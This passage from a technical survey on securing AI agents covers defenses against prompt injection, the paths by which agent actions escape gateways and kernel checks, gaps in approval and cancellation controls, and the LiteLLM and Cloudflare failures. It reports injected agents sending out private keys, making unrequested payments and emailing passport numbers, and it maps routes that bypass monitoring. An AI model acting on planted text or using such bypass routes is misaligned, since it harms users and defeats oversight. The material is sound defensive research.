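In the researchers' example, a setup guide from the web tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing every one would block normal work. Kairos keeps the new script in a copy of the files that only the agent can use. When the agent saves a new version, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks the transfer, and the judge now has good evidence for discarding the script.

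This differs from the monitors that Schneider analyzed, which can only let a program continue or stop it. Kairos can suppress an effect and carry it out later. How long it can wait depends on whether the agent needs a real answer:

| Effect | Can Kairos hold it? |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | Yes. The agent works on a copy. |
| A request whose reply only confirms success, such as a refund | Yes. The agent continues with a stand-in reply. |
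| A request whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a web page | No. Kairos has to decide before sending it. |
| The agent's reply to the person who assigned the task | No. Kairos doesn't control this text. |

Even fetching a web page can do harm, because an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests. Holding a refund gives the support agent's company only a little time, because the agent's next step is to tell the customer that the money is on its way. Kairos has to decide whether to allow the refund before that message goes out. If it refuses, it must tell the agent, because the agent's conversation still contains the stand-in reply.

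This hurts long tasks most. On AgentDyn, tasks under attack that continued past one held effect succeeded at 90% of their usual rate, compared with 62% for those that continued past two or more.

### Results on AgentDojo

The table shows attack success and harmless tasks completed, first without the defense and then with it.

| Design | Agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
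|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 11.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| FORGE, policy on each action's origin | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking | Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
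| NOMOS, travel | Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS, workspace | Gemma 4 26B | 7.3% → 0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| NOMOS, Slack | Gemma 4 26B | 70.5% → 0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable, because Hempel and colleagues ran those designs in one setup. They ran each configuration once, so Kairos's small gain in completed tasks may be due to chance. FORGE's starting rate is low partly because the agent already had a simple defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Yu and colleagues wrote the security policies for NOMOS because AgentDojo doesn't provide any, and they revised the banking policy after it blocked legitimate tasks.

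The Kairos figures also don't come from its virtual machine. AgentDojo's tools exist only as simulated objects, so Kairos received each tool's name and arguments through an adapter. In real use, Kairos would receive file operations and network requests, which contain less information about what the agent is trying to do.

Attacks succeed more often when attackers adapt them. When a language model rewrote the planted text over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded against Kairos, compared with 52.4% without a defense. In most of the attacks that still worked, the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judge treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

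### Permitted calls that do harm

An action can follow every rule and still serve an attacker. The NOMOS banking policy allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 11 of 140 attack runs with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent made payments that the planted text had requested to people in that history, sending $41,250 in total. In one run, the user had only asked a question, but the agent made four payments of $10,000. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tested this.

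In a travel task, the same model emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had named for a different message. The address met the policy's requirements, so the gate allowed the email.

Harm can also build up over individually harmless calls. A running total catches repeated refunds, and Tether's labels catch a secret that moves through several files. But labels that only rank how sensitive data is don't measure how much of it the agent has collected. Tether and Kairos give combined data the strictest label of any of its parts, so a file with 10,000 internal records is still labeled "internal". A rule that lets the agent email one internal record therefore also lets it email all 10,000.

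The company could label each record with its owner instead. A file that combines Kim's and Lee's orders would then have the label {Kim, Lee}. If the agent may send a customer only data labeled with that customer alone, it can't send the combined file to either of them. Tether accepts any labels that combine consistently, so it could support this rule. There is little evidence about how well such defenses work against attacks made entirely of legitimate steps. Hempel and colleagues say that no existing benchmark includes such attacks.

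The service that carries out a tool call often can't detect when the call departs from the user's task, because it receives a credential but not the task. Suppose an agent looks up Kim's order twice with the same token, once because Kim asked about a delivery and once because planted text told it to copy her home address into a public review. The order database receives two identical requests and can't distinguish them without information about what led to each. It is easier to stop the leak when the agent tries to post the review.

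### What it costs to follow the data

Information-flow tracking supplies some of that missing context, but nobody can reliably trace a value through a language model. Once an agent reads a stranger's email, the email may influence everything the agent writes afterward. A cautious system therefore treats all later output as untrusted and blocks much of the agent's legitimate work.

An agent completed 83.7% of harmless tasks without FORGE, but only 33.2% under FORGE's strict policy, which blocks important actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. A less strict policy, which checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, raised completion to 62.5% with almost no loss of security.

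Tether has a similar problem with files. If an agent searches every file on a computer for a word, it opens the secret ones too. Tether then treats the agent as having read them and may block its later actions, even if the search found nothing in those files.

How much legitimate work a rule blocks also depends on the job. NOMOS blocked few legitimate tasks in travel and banking, where users mostly named the hotel or payee. It blocked most of the work in Slack, where a user might ask for a summary of an article a colleague posted. The agent has to find that link by reading messages, just as it would find an attacker's link, so a rule that accepts only targets named by the user blocks both.

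Kairos avoids much of this loss by sending uncertain effects to a model. When Hempel and colleagues had it refuse all of them instead, the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, and security did not clearly improve. The model can use the task to recognize legitimate actions that the rules can't identify, but it also has to read text that an attacker may have written.

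The support agent can handle many refunds without such a judge, because the company's own systems supply the customer's address, the order and the price. Sending a replacement lamp to a customer's new home is harder, because the new address appears only in the email. The company has to either confirm the address another way or trust an unverified email.

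## Which actions never reach a checkpoint?

A company can require confirmation before its agent ships a replacement lamp to a new address, but the agent can bypass that rule if it has another way to change the shipping record. Complete mediation requires that no such route exist, and how close a company comes depends largely on what its agent can run. A support agent with three tools, all behind one gateway, has few ways to act. If the company then lets it run short scripts to calculate partial refunds, the gateway covers only part of what the agent can do, because a script can open files, start other programs and connect to other computers.

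### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to measure gaps of this kind. The 15 paths they counted run from a model's output to its effect, and most fall into a few broad classes:

- A remote tool call goes over the network to a tool server and can pass through a gateway on the way.
- A local tool call goes to a program on the agent's own machine, so it normally stays out of the network traffic that a gateway carries.
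- In a direct operation, the harness or a program it started opens a file or a network connection without calling a tool server.
- Background work continues after the tool call that started it has finished, or waits for a scheduler to run it later.
- Some effects have no ordinary tool call behind them. A harness may edit files by reading the changes out of the model's prose, for example, or a tool server may send a request back to the harness.

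Toyoda and colleagues compared eight placements for a control and worked out which paths each would check. The placements ranged from no control to one in the operating system's kernel, the core program that other software has to call to open a file, start a process or use the network.

| Placement | Paths checked | Information available to the check |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | None |
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | Full content of the calls it carries |
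| The same gateway, with direct outgoing connections blocked | 1 | Same |
| Gateway that also carries local tool calls, with direct connections blocked | 3 | Same |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The harness's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

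The table counts only the paths that a placement checks in every deployment. Whether a placement checks the other paths can depend on the setup. For instance, if the agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the harness may check the second agent's actions only if both agents use the same permission system. The kernel placement's count is below 15 because some tools change only the harness's own memory and a scheduled task may run in a program that the control doesn't monitor.

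Five paths escape every placement outside the kernel: the harness's own direct file operations, requests through a helper program on the same machine, tasks left with a scheduler, background processes, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining those placements doesn't help, because a combination covers only the paths that at least one of its members covers. The harness can check five other paths, including all three that a gateway can check, so adding a gateway to the harness covers no new paths. It does add information, because the gateway has the full request on its way to the tool server, while the harness has the session that led to it.

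Some of these classifications are debatable. One example of a direct operation, a coding agent's built-in file editor, starts with a tool call, so a harness that asks permission before each edit would seem to check it. An action that escapes a check may still be limited in what it can do. On a machine that blocks outgoing traffic, a background process can change local files, but it can't send the customer list to an outside website.

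### The measured runs

To test their analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions, which together used four of the 15 paths. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials. The test used no model, so every run contained the same actions.

A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what the machine did, and guardscope compared this record with the control's log. Any action that the sensor recorded but the control never evaluated had bypassed the control. Before each run, guardscope sent an action that the policy prohibited and waited for the refusal to appear in the log. Without that step, a control that was still starting up would appear to have gaps.

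When a harness's permission system and a Microsoft gateway ran together, they checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without a check. In another setup, blocking outgoing traffic stopped both direct network connections.

The kernel control did much worse than the analysis of its position suggested. Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane, which attaches its checks to particular points in the kernel called hooks. ActPlane checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls because none of its hooks covered the channels they used, and it missed one network message because of a documented gap. It also failed to load on two other kernel versions.

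The harness and ActPlane, the kernel control, missed almost entirely different actions. The harness checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so running both would have left only one unchecked. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining these two kinds of control but didn't test the combination.

The runs covered four paths and support the analysis for those. The results for the other 11 come from reasoning about each design. The study also didn't test how well any control resists an attacker. An action counts as checked even if a badly written policy then allows it, so a gateway that approves every refund would get the maximum score for the refund path.

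### What a kernel control can judge

Kernel monitoring has broad coverage but records little context. When the harness sends a refund request, the kernel records the process that opened the connection and the payments service's network address, but not the amount, the ticket, the tool or the customer's request. A kernel control, like a sandbox, can therefore stop a script from contacting an unknown server but can't stop an oversized refund. The kernel's record also includes activity by unrelated programs on the same machine.

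Kernel rules work better when the forbidden action is a command, a file change or a connection. For example, a rule in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a coding agent from committing code (saving it as a new version) until the tests have passed. A check on tool calls can miss a commit made by a script the agent wrote earlier. ActPlane tracks such effects with labels, much as Tether does, so the rule still applies inside the script.

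In a test on 190 recorded situations, 114 of which contained a violation, ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for a prompt filter and two kinds of tool-call check. When the forbidden action happened inside another program, the other three methods caught almost none of the violations. ActPlane also interfered with 18 of the 76 harmless cases, nearly always because a model had turned the written policy into too broad a rule. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of typical agent work with 32 rules loaded, and up to 8.4% in the heaviest test.

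A kernel normally refuses an action with a short error code, which gives an agent little information. When Zheng and colleagues removed ActPlane's explanations, the agent complied with the policy after 31% of detected violations, compared with 98% when it received them.

Kernel controls can't evaluate many policies. Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 policies from the instruction files of 64 software projects. About 45% concerned commands, file access or connections, singly or in sequence. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, and 17% were about the agent's reasoning or communication. Even a policy about commands is often incomplete as written. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" can't be enforced until somebody identifies the command that runs the tests.

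ActPlane lets the agent fill in such details, since it has already read the project. The agent therefore helps write its own rules, but it can only add to the ones loaded before it started, which the kernel enforces. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the rules the agent added may become useless, but the earlier ones stay in force.

In a separate test of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks, an unprotected agent did something unsafe in 106, and ActPlane prevented 78 of these. The 28 it didn't prevent included harmful messages, unsafe file contents and changes inside a service, such as an edit to a database.

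### Approvals that don't stop everything

An action can also bypass a person who is supposed to approve it. Developers often build harnesses with a framework, a library of ready-made agent code, and most frameworks offer ways to pause for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six widely used frameworks and found that no framework's controls fully did what they appear to do.

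Suppose the company requires approval for refunds over $100. In a single turn, the model generates a $150 refund request and an email telling the customer the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund but can send the email before the manager decides. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer may already have the email promising it.

All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK, let other actions run while the approval was pending. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run. To find out which actions run during the pause, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came in later steps or depended on the approval did.

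The other controls had gaps too:

- **Cancellation.** In all five Python frameworks, an action already running on a separate thread could take effect after the framework had reported the run as canceled. The JavaScript version of LangGraph had a similar problem.
- **Time limits.** Some frameworks reported that time had run out and the action still happened afterward. OpenAI's refused to put a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt, which is safer.
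- **Resuming.** LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning after an approval, so anything the step did before the pause happens twice. If that was a refund, the customer gets two. Three of the other frameworks keep a record of finished work and avoid this.

Developers of these frameworks could reply that they never promised to hold actions that nobody marked for approval. Khan argues only that the names and documentation lead people to expect more, not that every gap is a bug. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes pausing the whole workflow rather than a single branch.

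With live models, a consequential action went ahead during the pause for approval in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. Khan chose three tasks likely to cause the problem, and the test program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. When a model requested both together, the action was almost certain to go ahead during the pause.

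These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. On customer service tasks from an existing benchmark, the two models Khan tested mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. But when tasks called for two independent changes, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. Khan also found 13 public reports of failures in these controls. None described an action that went through while somebody was deciding, though a person might never notice it.

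Khan's remedy adds a gate outside the framework. Each action carries a run ID and an action ID, and the tool executes the action only after the gate releases it. The gate holds actions that need approval until a person decides, and it blocks any action it has already released or that comes from a canceled run. With the gate, no action escaped in the same 1,200 runs, and each write took about a millisecond longer.

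### Closing the other routes

The gate works only if every tool uses it, and a developer may forget to add the wrapper to one. On an ordinary network, the forgotten tool works normally and nobody notices that it skips the gate. If the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the gate, the same tool fails with a network error the first time it tries to act, as Khan confirmed with all five Python frameworks. Somebody will then probably fix it because it looks broken.

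Blocking outgoing traffic by default is called default-deny egress. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) applies it to Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. An agent there can reach only the gateway, the model and the service that looks up network addresses. Sandboxes for running code usually get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy, and requesting access triggers an approval step.

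Credentials provide another barrier. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the gateway holds all passwords and access keys, and the agent refers to them by placeholder names. The gateway inserts the real key only after it has authorized the call. If one of the support agent's scripts contacts the payments service directly, the script has no valid key, so the service refuses the request. This protects the refund path even if somebody has left a network route open, as long as the service requires a key.

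*Airlock* (2026) gives the agent fake credentials and replaces them with real ones in requests to approved destinations. It also applies file and network rules from outside the agent's virtual machine, so they cover every process inside, including the harness. It keeps a log of file access and connections where the agent cannot access it.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) adds a local copy of the code repository where a coding agent can save and combine versions as often as it likes. A person reviews the result before sending it to the public repository. The design deliberately leaves most of the agent's work unchecked, because that work can reach other people only through the review.

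Many deployments lack these basic protections. Both systems examined in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and outgoing network connections. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), an audit found 12 access keys in a settings file that loads when a user opens a terminal. The new design moved the keys to a separate proxy and gave each type of agent its own list of permitted destinations.

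Those lists take work to maintain. Large services often change their network addresses, so a rule that permits an address may stop working unless someone updates it regularly. Developers also need temporary exceptions while they build something new, and an exception that nobody removes becomes a permanent gap.

Blocking traffic and hiding keys do not prevent misuse of permitted destinations, such as the mail service. The gateway attaches the real key to any request its rules allow, so the services still need their own checks.

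A network block won't stop an agent from writing a file to a shared folder, where another program may act on it, so local effects need separate restrictions. Khan closed such channels in tests by having the kernel deny file writes, shared memory and connections to other local programs, and then allowed writes only in the tool's own folder. Each restriction may break a legitimate tool, so a company with a support agent might prefer to remove the script feature and calculate partial refunds in the payments service.

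Companies also have to check that their agents use the protected routes. The command-line tool in *aiAuthZ* scans an agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools for files, web access or commands overlap with those behind the gateway. This catches an obvious mistake, but only on machines where somebody runs the scan.

Even a leading AI developer can have trouble covering all its agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a test organized with the evaluation group METR, Rein and Kaufman (2026) estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, which METR has not evaluated.

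## What happens when a checkpoint breaks or is taken over?

Sending all of an agent's actions through a checkpoint doesn't guarantee protection, because the checkpoint can fail. It can stop responding, it can give wrong answers everywhere at once, or an attacker can take control of it. A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. For example, running ten copies of a gateway keeps traffic moving when one machine crashes, but a mistaken rule then reaches all ten, and an attacker has ten machines to try.

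### When a check stops answering

If the refund check goes down and fails closed, the customer with the broken lamp waits for the $60. If it fails open, every refund the agent requests goes through until the check is back, including any for $300.

A check that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If each refund has to pass three such checks, in the harness, at the gateway and at the payments service, and all three fail closed, the agent can issue refunds only while all three are working. If the checks fail independently, they are all working 0.999<sup>3</sup>, or about 99.7%, of the time, which leaves about 26 hours a year without refunds.

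If the checks fail open, the agent keeps working through those hours with less protection:

| Arrangement | Fail closed: refunds stopped per year | Fail open: at least one check missing | Fail open: every check missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Three independent checks | 26.3 hours | 26.3 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| Three checks that fail only when their shared decision point does | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |

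The 0.03 seconds is reassuring only if each of the three checks could have stopped the harm on its own. Only the check that keeps a running total can catch two $175 refunds for one chair, and it is unavailable for 8.8 hours a year even if the other two never fail.

These figures also apply only if outages are accidental. If a check fails open, an attacker who can overload it can choose when to disable it. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* lists such denial-of-service attacks among the main threats to a central decision point, and notes that an attacker might cut off a single branch office or employee instead of the whole organization. If the check fails closed, the same attack stops work, which may be the attacker's goal.

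A company can also choose something in between, such as having the payments service lower its own limit to $50 whenever the gateway is down. Most small refunds would still go through, and an attacker who caused the outage would gain little from each request.

### One bad file on every machine

Cloudflare's network sits in front of its customers' websites and checks the traffic to them, much as a gateway does for an agent's tools. One check uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, based on traits listed in a file. In 2025 Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to all its machines so the check could keep up with new bots.

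On November 18, 2025, that file took down most of the network's core traffic. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in database permissions that was meant to control access more precisely. The change made the query that built the file return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that read it had room for 200. When a file with more than 200 arrived, the software crashed instead of rejecting it.

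Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy at the time, and the two versions failed differently. The new one returned error pages, so in effect it failed closed. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots blocked large numbers of real visitors. A gateway's classifier could break in the same way and give every customer email the same score, and a monitor that only tests whether the classifier responds would not detect the failure.

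The first errors reached Cloudflare's customers at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Engineers had updated only part of the database, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. It kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack and made the cause hard to find. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down too.

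Other products failed because they depended on the same proxy. Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can reach their internal applications, turned away most people who tried to log in, though existing sessions kept working. Many customers also couldn't log in to the dashboard where they change their Cloudflare settings, because its login page used another Cloudflare check that was down. After the main fault was fixed, the backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard for most of another hour. A support agent that has waited three hours for its refund check could cause a similar surge by retrying every refund at once.

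A second outage followed on December 5, when engineers changed one of their security tools to try to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular web framework. The change broke 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the same weakness in both outages. The company released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, but sent configuration changes to the whole network within seconds.

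Google had a comparable failure on June 12, 2025, in Service Control, a system that checks requests against policies such as usage quotas. According to the company's report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had released a new version of the software region by region, but the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, so the staged release never tested it. Then somebody added a policy with blank fields, which spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control in every region. In the copy of the report posted by Ventrata (2025), a Google customer, Google says it would have caught the problem in staging if it had put the new feature behind a switch and turned it on gradually.

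Both companies ran their checks on many machines in many places, which protects against a broken machine or a power cut. It didn't help here because every machine read the same bad data.

### One gateway or fifty endpoints

Separate checks at each service avoid this kind of collapse, but having more checks makes it more likely that at least one contains a mistake. Suppose a company's agents use 50 services, and each service's check has an independent 2% chance of being misconfigured. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one is wrong. With a single gateway that is as likely to be misconfigured as any one of those checks, the chance is 2%.

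If 50 services share one gateway that has a 2% chance of failing, one service is exposed on average. The average is the same if each service has its own check with a 2% chance of failing independently. But the gateway has a 2% chance of exposing all 50 services at once, while the separate checks have about a 0.3% chance of exposing five or more.

The better choice depends on whether each additional mistake adds harm. If any of the 50 services would give an attacker the full customer list, one mistake is as bad as 50, and the gateway is much safer. If each service holds different data, the expected loss is the same either way. In that case, a company that could survive losing one service's data but not all of it should prefer separate checks.

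Assuming equal 2% rates favors separate checks, since engineers can inspect one gateway more thoroughly than 50 sets of rules. Assuming that the checks fail independently also favors them, because if all 50 owners copy their settings from the same example, any error in it will appear in all 50 checks.

A company can also use both the gateway and each service's own check. If each is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, the gateway and a given service's check would both be wrong only 0.04% of the time. This works for the refund limit if the payments team writes its own cap. But if both checks take the limit from one policy file, and somebody types $2,000 instead of $200, both will enforce the wrong limit.

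### The LiteLLM releases of March 2026

A broken gateway may let an attacker's requests through, but an attacker who controls the gateway can also steal the credentials it holds. On March 24, 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets programs call more than 100 language models through one interface. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026), programmers and automated systems download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day.

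The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to look for known vulnerabilities each time they built a new version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses that let a compromised copy of Trivy do so much damage. LiteLLM's build system didn't fix which version of Trivy to use, so it picked up the bad one. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived credentials for publishing new releases. Without changing LiteLLM's source code, the attackers used stolen credentials to upload their own versions directly to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages.

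LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and anything stored in environment variables, where many programs keep their access keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. The first version, 1.82.7, hid the code in the gateway program. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* adds that the second, 1.82.8, appeared 13 minutes later, and its malicious code ran whenever a Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. On many machines it also installed a back door that checked the attackers' server for new instructions about every 50 minutes.

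Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. The maintainers say they were live from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Trend Micro says the quarantine came about three hours after publication, and heise online reports that the packages were available until 16:00. The maintainers say the packages had been deleted by 16:00 and advise anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM with Python's standard installer between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for infection. A company deciding whether to replace its keys should use the longer window.

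Users of the official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs, were not affected. The image specifies the exact version of each component, so it didn't include the new packages.

The theft was discovered partly by luck. A bug in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. A researcher, whose plugin had installed LiteLLM in the background, investigated. Trend Micro suggests that the theft could otherwise have continued for days or weeks. When it published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed whether the attackers had used the stolen credentials.

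The incident is good evidence that a gateway is a valuable target for theft. A shared gateway may hold the keys for every agent it serves and every model provider those agents use, and malicious code that reads its environment can steal them all at once.

The attack is much weaker evidence that gateways are easier to break into than other software. The attackers got in through the build system, without defeating any check that a running gateway performed. The same method would have worked on any popular package, and Trend Micro says the wider campaign did not specifically target AI systems. Splitting the gateway into several smaller ones might not have helped, since all of them could have installed the same malicious update.

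The scanner is arguably the clearer case of a captured checkpoint. A vulnerability scanner needs broad read access, so an attacker who controls it can read the same things. Trend Micro cites an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that the compromised Trivy still scanned normally and produced normal output. Trivy's developers had known about an earlier break-in since at least March 1 and had begun replacing their credentials, but they didn't replace them all at once. The attackers used credentials that still worked to tamper with Trivy's releases on March 19.

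### When the flaw is in the gateway's own check

Two later vulnerabilities in LiteLLM bear more directly on gateways, because they were mistakes in the gateway's own code. *CVE-2026-42208 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes one in the step that checks a caller's key. The gateway inserted the key into a database query as part of the query's text. An attacker without a valid key could therefore send database commands in its place and read the gateway's database, which could include the credentials it managed. The attacker might also have been able to change the data.

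In *Security Update*, LiteLLM executives Dholakia and Jaffer say the practical impact depends on how a company had set up its gateway, including whether untrusted networks could reach it. LiteLLM had released a fix before publishing the advisory. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempted attack about 36 hours after the advisory entered GitHub's global database, and more than five days after it first appeared on LiteLLM's own page. The attacker went straight for the tables that hold access keys, model providers' credentials and the gateway's settings. The attempt is evidence of what attackers want from a gateway, but not of a successful theft, because Sysdig didn't observe any use of stolen keys afterward. In May, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

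Exploiting the other flaw required a valid key, but any key would work. According to The Hacker News (2026), two functions for previewing a tool server accepted a full server configuration, including a command to run, so any authenticated user could run commands on the gateway's machine. A key issued only to let the support agent call a model might therefore have been enough to take over the gateway meant to restrain the agent. CISA added this flaw to its list too.

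These cases make it harder to advise companies on when to update. In March, companies that stayed on an older version avoided the malicious packages, and the maintainers recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier as safe. But both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, the clean release that followed the attack, contained the flaw in the key check. Waiting a week before installing any update avoids most malicious releases that are discovered within hours, but it also leaves known flaws open while attackers are already trying to exploit them. One answer is to delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes after checking that they came from the developer. LiteLLM has since begun signing its Docker images so users can check this.

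### A flaw copied with the model

Training is also a single point of failure, though less obviously than a gateway, because every copy of a model version has the same parameters. If a certain wording gets the model to send out a company's customer list, it may work at every company that uses that version and has no other check to stop it.

A trained rule usually fails only on requests that trigger its flaw, and nobody may notice for months, whereas Cloudflare's proxy failed for every input at once. A trained rule also can't stop running while the agent keeps working, because the agent can't propose actions when its model is down.

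A model takes longer to repair than a gateway, however. An administrator can reverse a bad gateway rule in minutes. To repair a model, its developer has to collect examples of the failure, train on them, and test whether the new version has become worse at something else. Each company using the model then has to test its own agents on the new version before switching. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

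Providers can respond faster by adding a check outside the model, as Anthropic did with the new classifier that accompanied Fable 5's return in July. A company could also run some of its agents on a different model so that one flaw doesn't affect them all, but this helps only if the second model doesn't share it.

### Limiting the damage

The usual compromise is to write policy in one place and enforce it in many. Each enforcement point keeps a copy of the current policy so it can keep making decisions when the central service is down. Replicas help with ordinary breakdowns. If two copies of the refund check are each available 99.9% of the time, fail independently and can take over from each other instantly, both are down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. NIST recommends replicating enforcement or running it in a well-secured cloud environment, but warns that this doesn't eliminate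 the risk, because a hosting provider can accidentally take a decision point offline.

Bad policies need a different remedy, because they reach every replica. Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. If a machine receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If no good file is available, it fails open or closed, depending on which would do less harm for that product. The bot check now fails open, because Cloudflare would rather let some bots through than take its customers' websites down.

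Failing stale is riskier for permissions, because a gateway that can't load a new policy will keep granting access that the company has withdrawn. An expiry time limits the problem. For example, the gateway might use an old policy for 15 minutes and then refuse access to customer records until it receives a new one.

Staged rollouts are also better at catching rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. If a typo cuts the refund limit from $150 to $15, refusals jump and the system can reverse the change. If the typo raises the limit to $1,500 instead, nothing fails and no customer complains. The company can catch this error by sending a test refund for $151 at each stage and checking that the gateway refuses it, much as guardscope's developers sent a forbidden action before each of their runs.

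People also need a way to repair a checkpoint that is blocking them. Cloudflare's engineers lost time in both outages because security systems kept them out of the company's tools. Cloudflare has since created backup access routes for 18 key services and practiced using them with more than 200 staff. A backup route also bypasses the checkpoint, so it needs its own strong credentials and a record of each use. Changes meant to improve safety can also cause outages. Cloudflare (2026) traced an outage on February 20 to a change that automated a manual step, and automating such steps was one of the goals of the same safety program.

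None of this will stop an attacker who controls the decision point, since that attacker can approve harmful requests. NIST advises organizations to monitor the decision point, log and audit every change to its configuration, and allow access only from dedicated administrator accounts. It recommends the same protection for stored policies and traffic records, because an attacker can use them to work out which accounts are worth stealing. NIST also warns that an attacker might trick a software agent that manages security settings into granting more access. Such an agent may need only a key to log in, where a person would also need a second proof of identity. The support agent's company should therefore not let an agent that reads outside email edit the gateway's rules.

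The company can also limit what an attacker gains by taking over the gateway. If the gateway holds a master key to the order database, the attacker can read every order. With a short-lived token for each ticket instead, the attacker gets only the tokens that pass through during the break-in. If the payments service also enforces its own $200 limit on each order, which the gateway's administrators can't change, an attacker with full control of the gateway still can't get more than $200 for the lamp.

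## How accurate are rules, models and people as checkers, and how much delay do they add?

A simple rule can cap a refund, but judging whether a customer's email describes a broken lamp takes a model or a person, and that check has to happen at a point in the stack where the email is available.

Speed also limits the choice of checker. A single shell command can trigger many operations in the operating system's kernel, so a check there has to be a rule. Zheng and colleagues measured at most 69 microseconds of added delay per operation with 100 rules loaded. A gateway or harness handles far fewer events, which leaves time for a model to read some or all of them. A person can check only a few actions, and only those that can wait.

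A checker's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-stop rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, since a checker that blocks every refund request has a miss rate of zero.

### What rules can express

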